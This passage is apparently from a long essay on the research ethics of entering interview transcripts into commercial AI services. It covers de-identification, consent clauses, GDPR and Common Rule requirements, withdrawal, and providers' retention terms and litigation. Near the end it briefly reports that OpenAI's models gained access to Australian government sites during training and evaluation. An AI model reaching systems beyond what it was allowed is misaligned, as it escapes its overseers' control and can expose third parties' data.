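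Someone therefore has to check the output, as Huang recommends. The same model is a poor choice for this, because when Burkin had the language model review its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers. People make mistakes too. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians marked up the same British hospital records, and every disagreement arose because one of them had missed an identifier. For the nurse study, I expect a local tool followed by a careful reading by the researcher to work best.

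### Using an outside model to remove the identifiers

A researcher who asks a chatbot to remove the names from a raw transcript has already sent those names to the provider. The UK Data Service therefore tells researchers to run anonymisation tools locally. Transcription raises the same problem, so de-identification can justify sending edited text to an outside model but not the original audio.

Local tools avoid the problem. Burkin's program runs on a computer with a 16-gigabyte graphics card and takes a few seconds to process a hospital discharge summary. The alternative is an outside service that the institution has approved for identifiable data. Palacios and colleagues used models on Amazon's cloud under a business associate agreement that ruled out retention and training. But a researcher who can send raw transcripts to such a service can justify using it for the coding as well, without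 claiming that the data are de-identified. Removing names would still reduce the harm from a leak.

### The premise behind the view

The case for lighter review depends on the assumption that researchers can credibly de-identify what they send. This is often reasonable for short survey answers, but some data holders don't rely on it even for carefully prepared records. PhysioNet, for example, prohibits users from passing its de-identified hospital data to third parties, including through an API, although it sets conditions for those who use cloud services.

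For interviews, the premise is harder to defend. A transcript could contain no names, dates or wards and still describe an error that hospital staff remember. High recall shows that a tool can find the details someone has listed as identifying, but not whether a manager, or a model that can search the web, could recognise a nurse from the rest of her story. Re-identification experiments try to measure that risk.

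## The case for asking participants

A nurse may be better than the researcher or any software at identifying which details would let her manager recognise her. She also knows what she would lose if that happened. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that the researcher should tell her which AI service will receive which of her data, and that she should be able to refuse.

The duty to tell a nurse that her interview will go into a commercial AI model follows fairly easily from the Common Rule's test of what a reasonable person would want to know. Someone about to admit a serious drug error would presumably want to know that a technology company will receive her account. The case for also letting her refuse is that reasonable people differ. A nurse who reported her mistake at the time may not mind another copy of the story, but one who has never told anybody may mind very much, and a university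 contract or a de-identification standard treats them both the same way.

### What consent forms tell participants

UW-La Crosse wants consent forms to explain how a study uses AI, what data the tool will receive, what it will do with the data, and whether anyone can remove them later. Researchers who don't know what the tool will do with the data should say so. The university's sample clause, for a study that enters survey answers into ChatGPT, is only 98 words long. In it, the researchers promise to check the answers for identifying details first and to withhold demographic data such as age and race. They also warn that the answers "can't be individually removed", may help train the tool, and could reach other people who use them in unpredictable ways.

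The clause is frank, but it is accurate for only some AI accounts. The warning about training is probably wrong if the researcher has opted out of training or works under a university contract. She can also delete a chat, though not what a model has already learned from it. The clause also gives participants no way to refuse the use of AI and stay in the study, so a student who objects has to leave the open questions blank or drop out.

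Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025) gives researchers sample sentences to complete. A researcher who uses an outside transcription service names the company, links to its privacy policy and states whether it "may use" or "will not use" the recordings for training. Other sentences cover whether and for how long the company will keep the data. Rutgers asks for a sixth-grade reading level and makes the lead researcher responsible for reading the provider's terms before claiming that data are de-identified.

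Rutgers also tells researchers to mention, "if applicable", that participants may opt out of AI analysis or ask for an alternative, which leaves the researcher to decide whether to offer the choice. One sample sentence includes a promise that data processed by the AI "will be securely deleted" within a stated time. The researcher can get that figure only from the provider, so the form should attribute it to the provider.

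### Making the AI step optional

A British team asked patients separately whether AI could analyse their interviews. *Lived experiences of patients using positive airway pressure (PAP) therapy* (Mansell, Gowing and colleagues, 2025) describes planned interviews with up to 30 patients in 3DPiPPIn, a trial of customised masks for people who use a machine to keep their airways open during sleep. The researchers analyse the interviews themselves, then upload the transcripts to a language model for a second analysis. Patients can decline the second analysis and still be interviewed. The team planned to record how many patients agreed to it and to compare the model's themes with those the researchers found.

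Patients check their transcripts for accuracy before the researchers anonymise and upload them, so they can also notice revealing details. Because the main analysis doesn't depend on the model, a refusal has very little effect on the study.

The information supporting the choice was weaker. The protocol's account of the second analysis doesn't name the model and includes the claim that language models "do not directly access personal information". That is misleading because the model processes an uploaded transcript in full. The interviewer is also a clinician who has treated these patients for at least six months, and some people find it hard to refuse their own clinician. Patients do get at least 24 hours to decide.

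### A clause for the nurse study

Suppose the nurse researcher has a university ChatGPT account under a contract that rules out training, and her board has approved it for these transcripts. She could add this invented clause to the consent form, after checking each statement against the contract:

Researchers can ask participants to agree to AI analysis separately from taking part in the study. For example, a consent form could ask whether the researchers may use ChatGPT to help find themes in a participant's interview. It would explain that OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, would receive a written copy of the interview under a contract with the university, but not the recording. The researchers would first remove names, dates and wards, though someone who works with the participant might still recognise their story. The contract would bar OpenAI from training its AI on the interview.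 OpenAI says it removes most chats within 30 days after the researchers delete them, but it may keep some for longer, and its staff may read some to check for misuse. If a participant refused, a researcher would study the interview without AI, and the team would not tell the participant's employer what they chose. The researchers would wait two weeks after the participant had checked the transcript before sending it, and the participant could change their mind until then. Later, the researchers could delete the chat but could not promise that every copy would be gone.

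The clause names the product and the company because nobody can look up "an AI tool". It avoids the word "anonymous", which a nurse might take to mean that her colleagues couldn't recognise her. It attributes the 30-day figure to OpenAI because the researcher can't check it.

The researcher offers to study the interview without AI, so a nurse can refuse the upload and still take part. The two-week wait before the upload probably protects her most, because if she refuses in that time, there is no outside copy to delete. If she ticks neither box, the researcher should treat that as a no.

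### Interviews from before anyone thought of AI

Now suppose the researcher interviewed the nurses in 2021. She needs an amendment in any case, and the board also has to decide whether the nurses' old consent covers the change. That depends largely on what they were promised on the consent form. These wordings are invented, but forms often contain similar ones.

| Old wording | Does it cover an AI service under contract? |
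|---|---|
| "Only the research team will see your interview" | No. The researcher should ask again |
| "Companies that help us process data must keep it confidential" | Probably, if the contract imposes that duty |
| "We will keep your information confidential" | Unclear. The board has to judge what the nurses would have expected |
| "Researchers may use your information in future studies" | It allows new studies, but doesn't settle which companies may handle the data |

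None of these would cover a consumer account on which the provider trains, because training serves the company's own purposes.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb discuss a related problem, researchers and institutions training AI on de-identified research data. Most clinical consent forms let participants give general permission for further research, but probably few if any mention training AI. They accept that the general permission could be read to cover AI training, but they expect some participants would be upset to learn that their data had been used this way. They suggest that boards consider telling new participants and letting them opt out where possible. Coding transcripts with a model that doesn't learn from them is a smaller step than training one, but participants may be just as surprised.

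A board can waive consent under the Common Rule if the study meets five conditions:

1. It involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The researcher could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable information, the researcher could not practicably do it with non-identifiable information instead.
4. The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, participants receive relevant information afterwards.

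The 2021 nurse study would fail the second condition if the researcher still had contact details. The fourth condition would also be hard to meet if the consent form had promised that only the team would see the interviews. A waiver looks more plausible for two thousand interviews from 2005 if the university has destroyed the participants' contact details, but the board would still have to find that using the AI service poses only minimal risk.

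Asking participants again can itself reveal that they took part in the study. For example, a nurse's employer could see a message about it in her hospital inbox, so the researcher should use private contact details and a neutral subject line.

Different rules apply if another researcher wants identifiable transcripts for a new study. One option is broad consent, introduced in the 2017 revision, in which participants agree in advance to let an institution store their identifiable information and share it with researchers for future studies. The consent form must describe the types of research, the information involved, the kinds of institutions or researchers who might use it, and how long they may do so.

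Broad consent wouldn't help the original researcher, who is still doing the study the nurses joined. It also requires institutions to track every refusal, because if someone refuses broad consent, a board cannot later waive consent for the same storage or reuse. A broad consent from 2020 might well permit a new study of medication errors, but a nurse who read that "university researchers" would use her interview had no reason to expect an AI company to receive it.

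### Purpose and notice under European law

The purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect personal data only for specified purposes and bars them from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Scientific research counts as a compatible later use if researchers adopt suitable safeguards.

A university that replaces hand coding with AI in the same study hasn't changed its purpose, so this principle will seldom stop it. Training a provider's models on the data is different. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addresses the limits of the research exception in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Under the draft, anyone who reuses research data for a purpose other than research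 generally has to test whether the two purposes are compatible. A company that used nurses' confessions to improve its chatbot would have trouble passing that test.

The duty to inform participants matters more for AI coding. The draft lists changes that researchers should tell participants about before making them, including:

- new research partners whom participants would not expect to receive their data, particularly outside Europe
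- substantially longer storage
- a change in risk, for example from "novel or untested technology"

An AI provider working under contract may not count as a research partner, but a European board could reasonably apply the last item to interviews from 2021. Researchers who cannot reach participants directly should inform them through channels such as a website, notices in places they visit, or a trade union. For the nurses, the union would be better than a poster on the ward, because their managers would also read the poster.

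Consent can be confusing in European research because the word has two meanings. Researchers ask a nurse for consent to take part in a study for ethical reasons, but the university may have a different legal basis for handling her data, such as a law that authorises research in the public interest. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a summary of the draft, advises researchers to keep the two kinds of consent separate in their forms. A university could therefore offer the nurses a choice about AI as an ethical safeguard without making consent its legal basis. That may be wise where participants are in a weak position, because the EDPB advises against relying on consent if there is any doubt that people can give it freely.

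The draft also describes a European form of broad consent, for research whose exact purposes nobody knows yet. People can agree to an area of research, such as oncology or criminology, but "scientific research" alone is too vague. Because the consent is broad, researchers should add safeguards such as independent review and published details of each project. In one example, a group of hospitals may add new treatment data for five years and then must ask the patient again. The alternative is dynamic consent, in which researchers ask again for each new project or stage. This suits an AI step that nobody planned, provided the researchers have kept in touch with participants. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026) encourages American boards that use broad consent to compare their practice with the European version.

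These guidelines are not final. The EDPB adopted them for consultation on 15 April 2026 and took comments until 25 June, but its consultation page still showed no final version on 3 December. The GDPR itself may also change. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, from 27 November 2026, discusses upcoming negotiations over a definition of scientific research in the regulation.

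In Britain, a 2025 act clarifies when consent can cover broader areas of related research. Guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), reflects this change. Researchers must still follow the relevant ethical standards.

### What withdrawal can undo

When a nurse withdraws after the upload, her words may be in several places, and the researcher controls only some of them.

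| Where the words are | What the researcher can do | What the form can promise |
|---|---|---|
| The study's own files | Delete the recording, transcript and coded extracts, but not quotations already in print | Deletion on request until a stated date |
| The chat or uploaded file | Delete it from the account | That the researcher will delete it promptly |
| The provider's logs and flagged text | Ask the provider, which may refuse or have a legal duty to keep them | A request, and the provider's stated period |
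| A model trained on the text | Nothing practical | Nothing |

Rutgers includes a sentence telling participants that data "typically cannot be withdrawn" once someone has used them to train AI. The best protection is to choose a service that doesn't train on participant data, so that training never prevents a participant from withdrawing an interview.

A form that promises to "delete all your data" would mislead people. It could also do practical harm. A nurse, for example, might speak more freely because she believed she could withdraw everything later.

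When a participant withdraws, American researchers don't always have to delete even their own copies of the data. Long-standing OHRP guidance allows them to keep analysing data they collected before the withdrawal, if the analysis fits the approved plan. They may also agree to destroy the data, and a researcher who promised to do so should keep that promise.

European participants have a right to erasure, with exceptions. If consent was the legal basis and a participant withdraws it, the university must erase the data on request unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. It can also refuse if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB considers refusal easier to justify in a small study, where each person's data matter more. This is a problem for the nurses, because people in a small study are also easier to recognise. A university that expects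 to refuse such requests should tell participants this when it collects their data.

### What participants think

Research on data sharing gives some idea of how people might respond, though most of it concerns sharing with scientists rather than with an AI service. In *Clinical Trial Participants' Views of the Risks and Benefits of Data Sharing* (2018), Mello, Lieou and Goodman surveyed 771 current and recent trial participants at three American medical centres. Of these, 93% said they would probably let university scientists use their data, and 82% said the same of scientists at for-profit companies. About a third worried that someone might use the data for marketing, and 30% worried about theft.

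These results suggest that many participants would accept a company's involvement if it served research. They are weaker evidence about the nurses. The respondents had already agreed to join a trial, they answered before ChatGPT existed, and few of them would have lost a job if their data had leaked. They also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they tick on a form. Mansell and colleagues plan to count how many patients accept the AI analysis, which would give more direct evidence, though from at most 30 people, each asked by their own clinician.

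How researchers ask can matter more than participants' attitudes. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data in Scientific Research* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) is a review that includes only one study that used both methods. In that study, 21% of people agreed when they had to opt in, and 95.6% remained when they had to opt out. Firm opinions can't easily explain such a large gap. Many people probably did nothing and were counted according to the default the researchers had chosen. Having an interviewer sit with participants while they read the form avoids much of this problem, because they have to tick one box or the other.

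### Refusals, long forms and careless practice

Refusals can distort a study if participants who don't want their data entered into an AI model have to leave. Suppose 600 of 2,000 nurses have made a serious error, and half of those 600 refuse, but only a tenth of the other nurses do. The study would keep 300 nurses who had made a serious error and 1,260 who had not, so it would estimate that 19% had made one, when the true figure is 30%.

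Letting refusers stay in the study solves that problem but creates some work. In the large study, if a tenth of participants declined AI, the team would have to code 200 interviews by hand, ten times as many as in the whole twenty-nurse study. The two groups' interviews would also be coded differently. If the model misses implied meaning that human coders notice, the refusers' interviews will seem richer for reasons that have nothing to do with the nurses. The 3DPiPPIn design avoids this because people analyse every interview, but it saves no time. A large team could instead measure the difference by having people also code a random sample of the consenting nurses' interviews.

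Longer consent forms are a smaller problem than critics might fear. The invented clause runs to about 200 words, and a researcher could shorten it by moving the retention details to a separate sheet. Participants may still skim it along with the rest of the form. A researcher conducting twenty interviews can explain the clause aloud and answer questions. That is impossible in an online survey of thousands, where one plain sentence and a tick box may inform more people than a full page.

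A more serious objection is that researchers can come to rely on consent instead of reducing risk. The Common Rule lists minimising risk and seeking consent as separate criteria, so a board cannot approve an unnecessary risk just because participants have accepted it. If the researcher can switch off training on the data with one click, she should do so even if all twenty nurses would have allowed it. A nurse's consent also does not cover a colleague or patient she describes.

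Finally, a nurse can agree only to the terms in force when she signs, and a provider may change them later. One of Rutgers' sample clauses is a promise to notify participants of major changes. To keep that promise, the researcher needs current contact details for every nurse, and someone has to keep checking the provider's terms for changes.

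## Whether providers' terms protect data for the life of a study

The nurse researcher may finish coding her transcripts in a week, but a nurse who admitted a fatal error could still lose a job over it ten years later. The board approves the study on the provider's terms at the time, but those terms matter for as long as the provider holds a copy of the data. During that period, the provider can change its terms, or a court can override them. A product can also show data to people the researcher didn't expect, and staff can put data into a tool that nobody approved.

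### Changes of terms

Anthropic made the best-documented change in August 2025. Until then, it had trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the new policy, which allowed training unless users opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the same change as giving users a choice. Both descriptions are fair, because existing users had to choose a setting in a pop-up by 8 October to keep using Claude, but anyone who accepted without changing the switch agreed to training.

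Anthropic also extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training on their data. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to Claude for Work, Claude for Education or the API, including API access through Amazon or Google.

The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. If a researcher had entered transcripts into a personal Claude account in May 2025 and then left the chat alone, the old terms would still have governed it. But if she reopened it in November with training switched on, even to ask one more question, the new terms would have applied to the chat, presumably including the transcripts.

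Most changes are smaller but frequent. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes that took effect between December 2024 and July 2026, or about one every three months. Several only clarified wording. The latest, which again applied only to consumer accounts, added details about the data Anthropic shares when a user connects Claude to another company's service. At that pace, a researcher running a three-year study on a personal account would have about a dozen updates to read, and most would make no difference to her participants.

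Business customers can lose protections too. If a university had approved "Claude with zero data retention" before Anthropic's 30-day storage rule of June 2026, that description would no longer have been accurate for the most capable models.

Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving less data with the provider. If the nurse researcher codes all twenty transcripts in one week and then deletes the chats, a change of terms the following year would affect little of her data, but every change could matter if she keeps the chats for the whole study to go back to them. A board could reasonably set a deletion date and ask her to check the terms again before each new upload.

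### When a court orders a provider to keep chats

Deleting the chats works only if the provider is free to delete them, and in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep them. The New York Times had sued the company for copying its articles to train ChatGPT, and the newspaper and other publishers wanted to preserve chats that might show ChatGPT reproducing their work. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, dates the order to 13 May. The order covered even temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

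According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers without zero retention. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention.

A business contract did not guarantee exemption from the order. The order covered Team, a business product, even though OpenAI did not train on Team customers' data by default. Enterprise customers were exempt because the magistrate judge clarified on 27 May, two weeks after the order, that it excluded them. Without that clarification, their contracts might not have protected them, since OpenAI keeps deleted Enterprise and Edu conversations if the law requires it. Zero retention gave firmer protection because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve.

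OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users. District judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he suggested OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for a legal process. A board that read "within 30 days, unless we are legally required to retain them" in 2024 might have dismissed the legal exception as boilerplate.

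The preservation order lasted just over four months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025, except for accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them news sites. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

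In October 2025, OpenAI described the remaining material as "limited historical" data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could open, but gave no date for deleting it. The lawsuit continues, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the judge had yet to decide whether the training was lawful.

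If the nurse researcher had used a personal ChatGPT Plus account in June 2025 and deleted her chats the same day, OpenAI would still have kept them. The October agreement would have allowed OpenAI to delete them if she worked in London, but if she worked in the United States, they could still be in storage. A consent form promising that the data "will be securely deleted" within 30 days would have become false through no fault of hers. To stay accurate, the form would have needed to attribute the 30 days to OpenAI and warn that some chats might be kept longer.

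### When the other side's lawyers read them

The publishers also wanted to read users' chats. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) reports that they first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute then narrowed to a random sample of 20 million, which OpenAI had drawn from consumer chats dated December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business (the new name for Team) and API customers.

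On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld the orders to hand over the sample, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had offered to search the chats itself and supply only the relevant ones. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that OpenAI lost because Stein found the magistrate judge had properly weighed users' privacy, given that the publishers would receive 20 million chats out of tens of billions and OpenAI would remove identifying information first. Even chats that reproduced no articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence.

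OpenAI has since complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the publishers' side from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. Only outside lawyers and their technical consultants were to have access. These restrictions are serious, and a nurse's manager is very unlikely to see anything through this route.

De-identification is less reassuring. *OpenAI slams court order* reports that OpenAI itself objected to the process because it leaves private details in the chats if they don't identify anyone. Software without information about the hospital could classify a nurse's account of the night a patient died as non-identifying and leave it in.

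A large study is much more likely than a small one to appear in the sample. Suppose OpenAI drew its 20 million chats from 20 billion, giving each a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection. If a researcher had pasted 20 transcripts into separate consumer chats, the chance that the sample included at least one would be about 2%. With 2,000 transcripts, it would be about 86%. The 20 billion is a guess, but the sample may well contain research interviews. Nobody in the lawsuit has a reason to look for them, and a Certificate of Confidentiality would not help a participant if nobody had noticed their transcript.

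Other providers have received similar demands. Belanger reports that Microsoft agreed to share 8.1 million Copilot logs in the same litigation, and OpenAI says in its account of the lawsuit that Anthropic was willing to produce five million conversations in another case. In *US court fight over ChatGPT discovery shows limits of privacy defense*, Whitford (2026) takes OpenAI's defeat as a sign that users' privacy will not necessarily keep chat logs out of court.

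In July 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI asked the judge to punish the company for deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Whoever is right, the motion gives every provider a reason to stop routine deletion as soon as someone sues it, and AI companies face dozens of copyright suits.

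### Products that show data to other people

The preservation order and the handover of chats did not affect ChatGPT Edu. However, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers' project metadata across universities*, reported on 11 March that users at several universities could see details of their colleagues' projects. This affected people who had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in folders called repositories.

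Luc Rocher, an associate professor at Oxford, found that he could see the names of private repositories, how often their owners had used ChatGPT on each project, and when those conversations had begun. Thousands of people at a university could see the same things. Rocher worked out from these details that a student was using OpenAI's tools on an article for submission, and the student confirmed it. Rocher told Oxford and OpenAI, and went to the press after finding both responses inadequate.

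No private code or files leaked, and the cause seems to have been a sharing setting that users misunderstood. For most studies the exposure would be trivial. It could matter if the nurse researcher worked at a university that also runs the nurses' hospital and had named her repository "burns-unit-drug-errors". Her colleagues would learn what she was studying and where, though not who had talked to her. A contract between the university and OpenAI does little to prevent this, because it also covered the people who could see the repository names.

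### Staff who use the wrong tool

The two best-documented cases of people entering other people's data into ChatGPT both involved government staff. Neither concerned research, but a hurried research assistant might do the same.

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, a tool the authority had not approved. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows about applicants to a housing programme for flood victims. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet included names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information.

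AI Incident Database's *Incident 1228* dates the first public disclosure to 6 October, almost seven months after the upload. At that time, the NSW Reconstruction Authority thought the breach might affect up to 3,000 people. Forensic analysts later confirmed 2,031. The authority has found no evidence that any outsider obtained the data. But in a public register of breaches dated March 2026, a year after the upload, it listed the time the information had been available as "Ongoing", which suggests it still could not say that the data were gone.

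Council staff in the Dutch city of Eindhoven put residents' and employees' data into public AI websites, including ChatGPT, in the autumn of 2025. The uploads included internal reports, CVs and files about young people in care, according to Illingworth's *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*. The council discovered the uploads by checking a sample of its outgoing internet traffic. It reported them to the Dutch privacy regulator on 23 October and banned public AI sites the same day.

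The council at first could not establish how much its staff had uploaded. In June 2026 the Dutch broadcaster NOS reported that they had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in a single month. It also reported that the council had asked OpenAI to delete the files and that OpenAI had not confirmed the deletion. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

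Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) mentions a smaller, earlier case in which a family doctor's assistant entered patients' private information into a program based on ChatGPT.

The staff who made these uploads were not using an approved service, so better terms on one would not have prevented the uploads. The uploads also show that an institution can be slow to learn what data it has lost. Eindhoven found its leak only because someone looked at the traffic, and that check would miss a doctoral student who pastes transcripts into a phone app at home.

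### What institutional contracts prevented

The type of account made a large difference in these cases.

| Event | Personal accounts | Team or small-business plans | API | Enterprise and education plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 change on training | Affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Order to preserve OpenAI chats, 2025 | Affected | Affected | Affected, unless the customer had zero retention | Not affected |
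| Handover of 20 million ChatGPT chats, 2026 | Affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Project names visible to colleagues, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Affected in ChatGPT Edu |

Supporters of approved services can fairly cite this as good evidence against personal accounts. A researcher with a university ChatGPT Edu or Claude for Education licence would have avoided the three exposures that involved the content of chats.

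Contracts only partly explain why some accounts were exempt from Anthropic's new training policy and from the preservation order in the OpenAI litigation. Anthropic chose whom its policy would cover, though it would have had trouble imposing the policy on customers whose contracts ruled it out. In the OpenAI case, a judge set the limits. A plaintiff with a different complaint, such as a hospital suing over what its staff did with an enterprise account, might need the logs that the publishers did not seek, and no private contract can prevent a court from ordering their preservation.

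Supporters of the strict view can point out that none of the four events would have affected a transcript on a university server. A lawyer could still demand the transcript, but the demand would go to the university, which knows what it promised the participants. The government cases support the strict view less, because Eindhoven's ban came after the leak and the worker in New South Wales used a tool that the authority had never authorised.

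The handover of chats offers some support to people who rely on de-identification, since Stein treated the removal of identifiers as a real protection for users. For people who rely on consent, the difficulty is that no participant in 2024 could have known about an order made in 2025, but they can still tell participants in one sentence that a court might make the company keep or hand over its copy of their data.

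### Why a lack of known harm proves little

None of these cases includes a research participant known to have been harmed by a researcher's use of a commercial model. This is mildly reassuring, since if people regularly lost their jobs over leaked interviews, some would probably have complained by now.

But many things have to happen before such a harm becomes public. A manager who reads a leaked transcript has no reason to tell the nurse how the hospital found out, and the nurse may blame a colleague. If she suspects the study, she would need the researcher to admit using an AI service, and the researcher may not know what the provider did with the text. If each harmful leak had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 60% chance that none had become public after ten such leaks.

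The government cases became public partly because of duties that many research teams don't have. New South Wales law requires its agencies to keep a register of public notifications about serious breaches, and Eindhoven was accountable to a privacy regulator. A small American study with no health records and no federal funding may not have to report a breach to anyone outside the university.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

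Audits could test whether providers delete data as promised. An auditor could enter 300 invented transcripts, each with a unique phrase, delete them, and search the provider's logs and backups after 30 days. If none remained, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such deletions fail. The auditor would need access to the provider's systems. The test should include transcripts that trigger the misuse filters, because providers keep those longest.

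In a deletion certificate, the provider would state in writing that it had removed particular files by a certain date, and list any copies it had kept and why. Such a certificate could have helped Eindhoven's council. The researcher would still have to trust the provider's own search, but would learn something if the provider refused to certify the deletion. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI could not have honestly certified the deletion of a ChatGPT Plus chat because a court had ordered it to keep such chats, and a researcher who asked for a certificate would have learned about the order.

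Incident reports would help most in assessing harm. Universities could record every case in which participant data went into an unapproved tool and publish yearly totals. Providers would also have to report incidents quickly. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, describes a different kind of incident, in which OpenAI's models gained access to Australian government sites during internal training and evaluation in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the authorities in September, through a general email address. A university contract that requires "prompt" notice without specifying a number of days could allow an equally long delay.

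Until such evidence exists, a board can't know how often providers fail to keep their terms. It can require an account type that the known failures didn't affect, keep the upload short, and prefer zero retention where the functions allow it. For interviews that could end a career, it should also ask what would happen to participants if the provider still had a copy that its promises no longer protected.

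## Whether removing identifiers still protects participants

If a provider keeps a transcript longer than expected, or a court gives it to someone's lawyers, the nurse may still be safe if no reader can identify her. American and European law test this differently, and her transcript could pass one test and fail another. Most of the tests depend on how hard it is to identify someone, and AI models with web search have made identification much easier.

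### American standards

Under the Common Rule, private information is identifiable if the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator", or is attached to the information. The rule covers the nurse researcher's study even if she removes every identifier, because she interviewed the nurses. It may not cover a second researcher who receives only coded transcripts. According to 2018 HHS guidance, he could stay outside the rule by agreeing with whoever holds the key to the code that he will not see it while the nurses are alive. If he later identifies one of them, his project becomes human subjects research and needs review unless it is exempt.

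HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to de-identify data under HIPAA, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 types of identifier: names; places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of most ZIP codes; dates more precise than a year, and ages over 89; telephone and fax numbers; email, web and IP addresses; Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; biometric identifiers such as voiceprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

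Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgement rather than a fixed list of identifiers. According to the National Law Review, the expert uses statistical or scientific principles to determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying someone is "very small". The expert has to consider what the recipient could learn by combining the data with other reasonably available information. When researchers upload data to a commercial model, the provider is an anticipated recipient, and information on the web counts as reasonably available.

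Both routes protect the patient. Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers are those of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members, so a transcript could meet the standard with the nurse's full name still in it. The Common Rule is broader in this respect, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison lists age, occupation and employer among the details that may make data identifiable under it.

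### Coded data under European law

Under the GDPR, data are pseudonymised if nobody can link them to a person without extra information, such as a key, that the organisation stores separately and protects. They remain personal data for an organisation that holds that information. Data are anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only if nobody could identify the person by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved.

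*EDPS v SRB*, the 2025 ruling on telling people about transfers, held that coded data are not always personal data for every recipient, because coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). In that case, an EU agency had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and sent some of the comments in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte. The court also held that an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who expresses it, which would apply to much of what a nurse says in an interview.

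The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way as that regulation. That definition may survive the current reform of the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October 2026 that EU governments had agreed to keep it and add standards for pseudonymisation, but negotiations were still to come. The ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

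### One transcript under different rules

Suppose the nurse researcher removes all names, dates and wards from a transcript but keeps the story of the error. She stores the key separately at the university.

| Rule | Whose knowledge matters | Result for this transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule, her own study | Nobody's, because she interviewed the nurse | The rule applies whatever she removes |
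| Common Rule, another researcher's project | The other researcher's | The rule may not apply if he can't get the key or readily recognise the nurse |
| HIPAA, Safe Harbor | The covered organisation's | Probably passes, unless the organisation knows that the story identifies the patient |
| HIPAA, Expert Determination | The anticipated recipient's | Depends on what the provider could find out about the patient |
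| GDPR, the university | The university's | Personal data, because it holds the key |
| GDPR, the provider | The provider's | Possibly not personal data |
| Certificate of Confidentiality | Anyone's | Probably protected, because even a very small risk of identification is enough |

When a researcher writes "de-identified under HIPAA" on her application, the ethics board still does not know whether anyone could recognise the nurse in the transcript. In Europe, the same transcript is probably not anonymous while the researcher's university keeps the key linking it to the nurse's identity.

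### Six scientists matched to their publications

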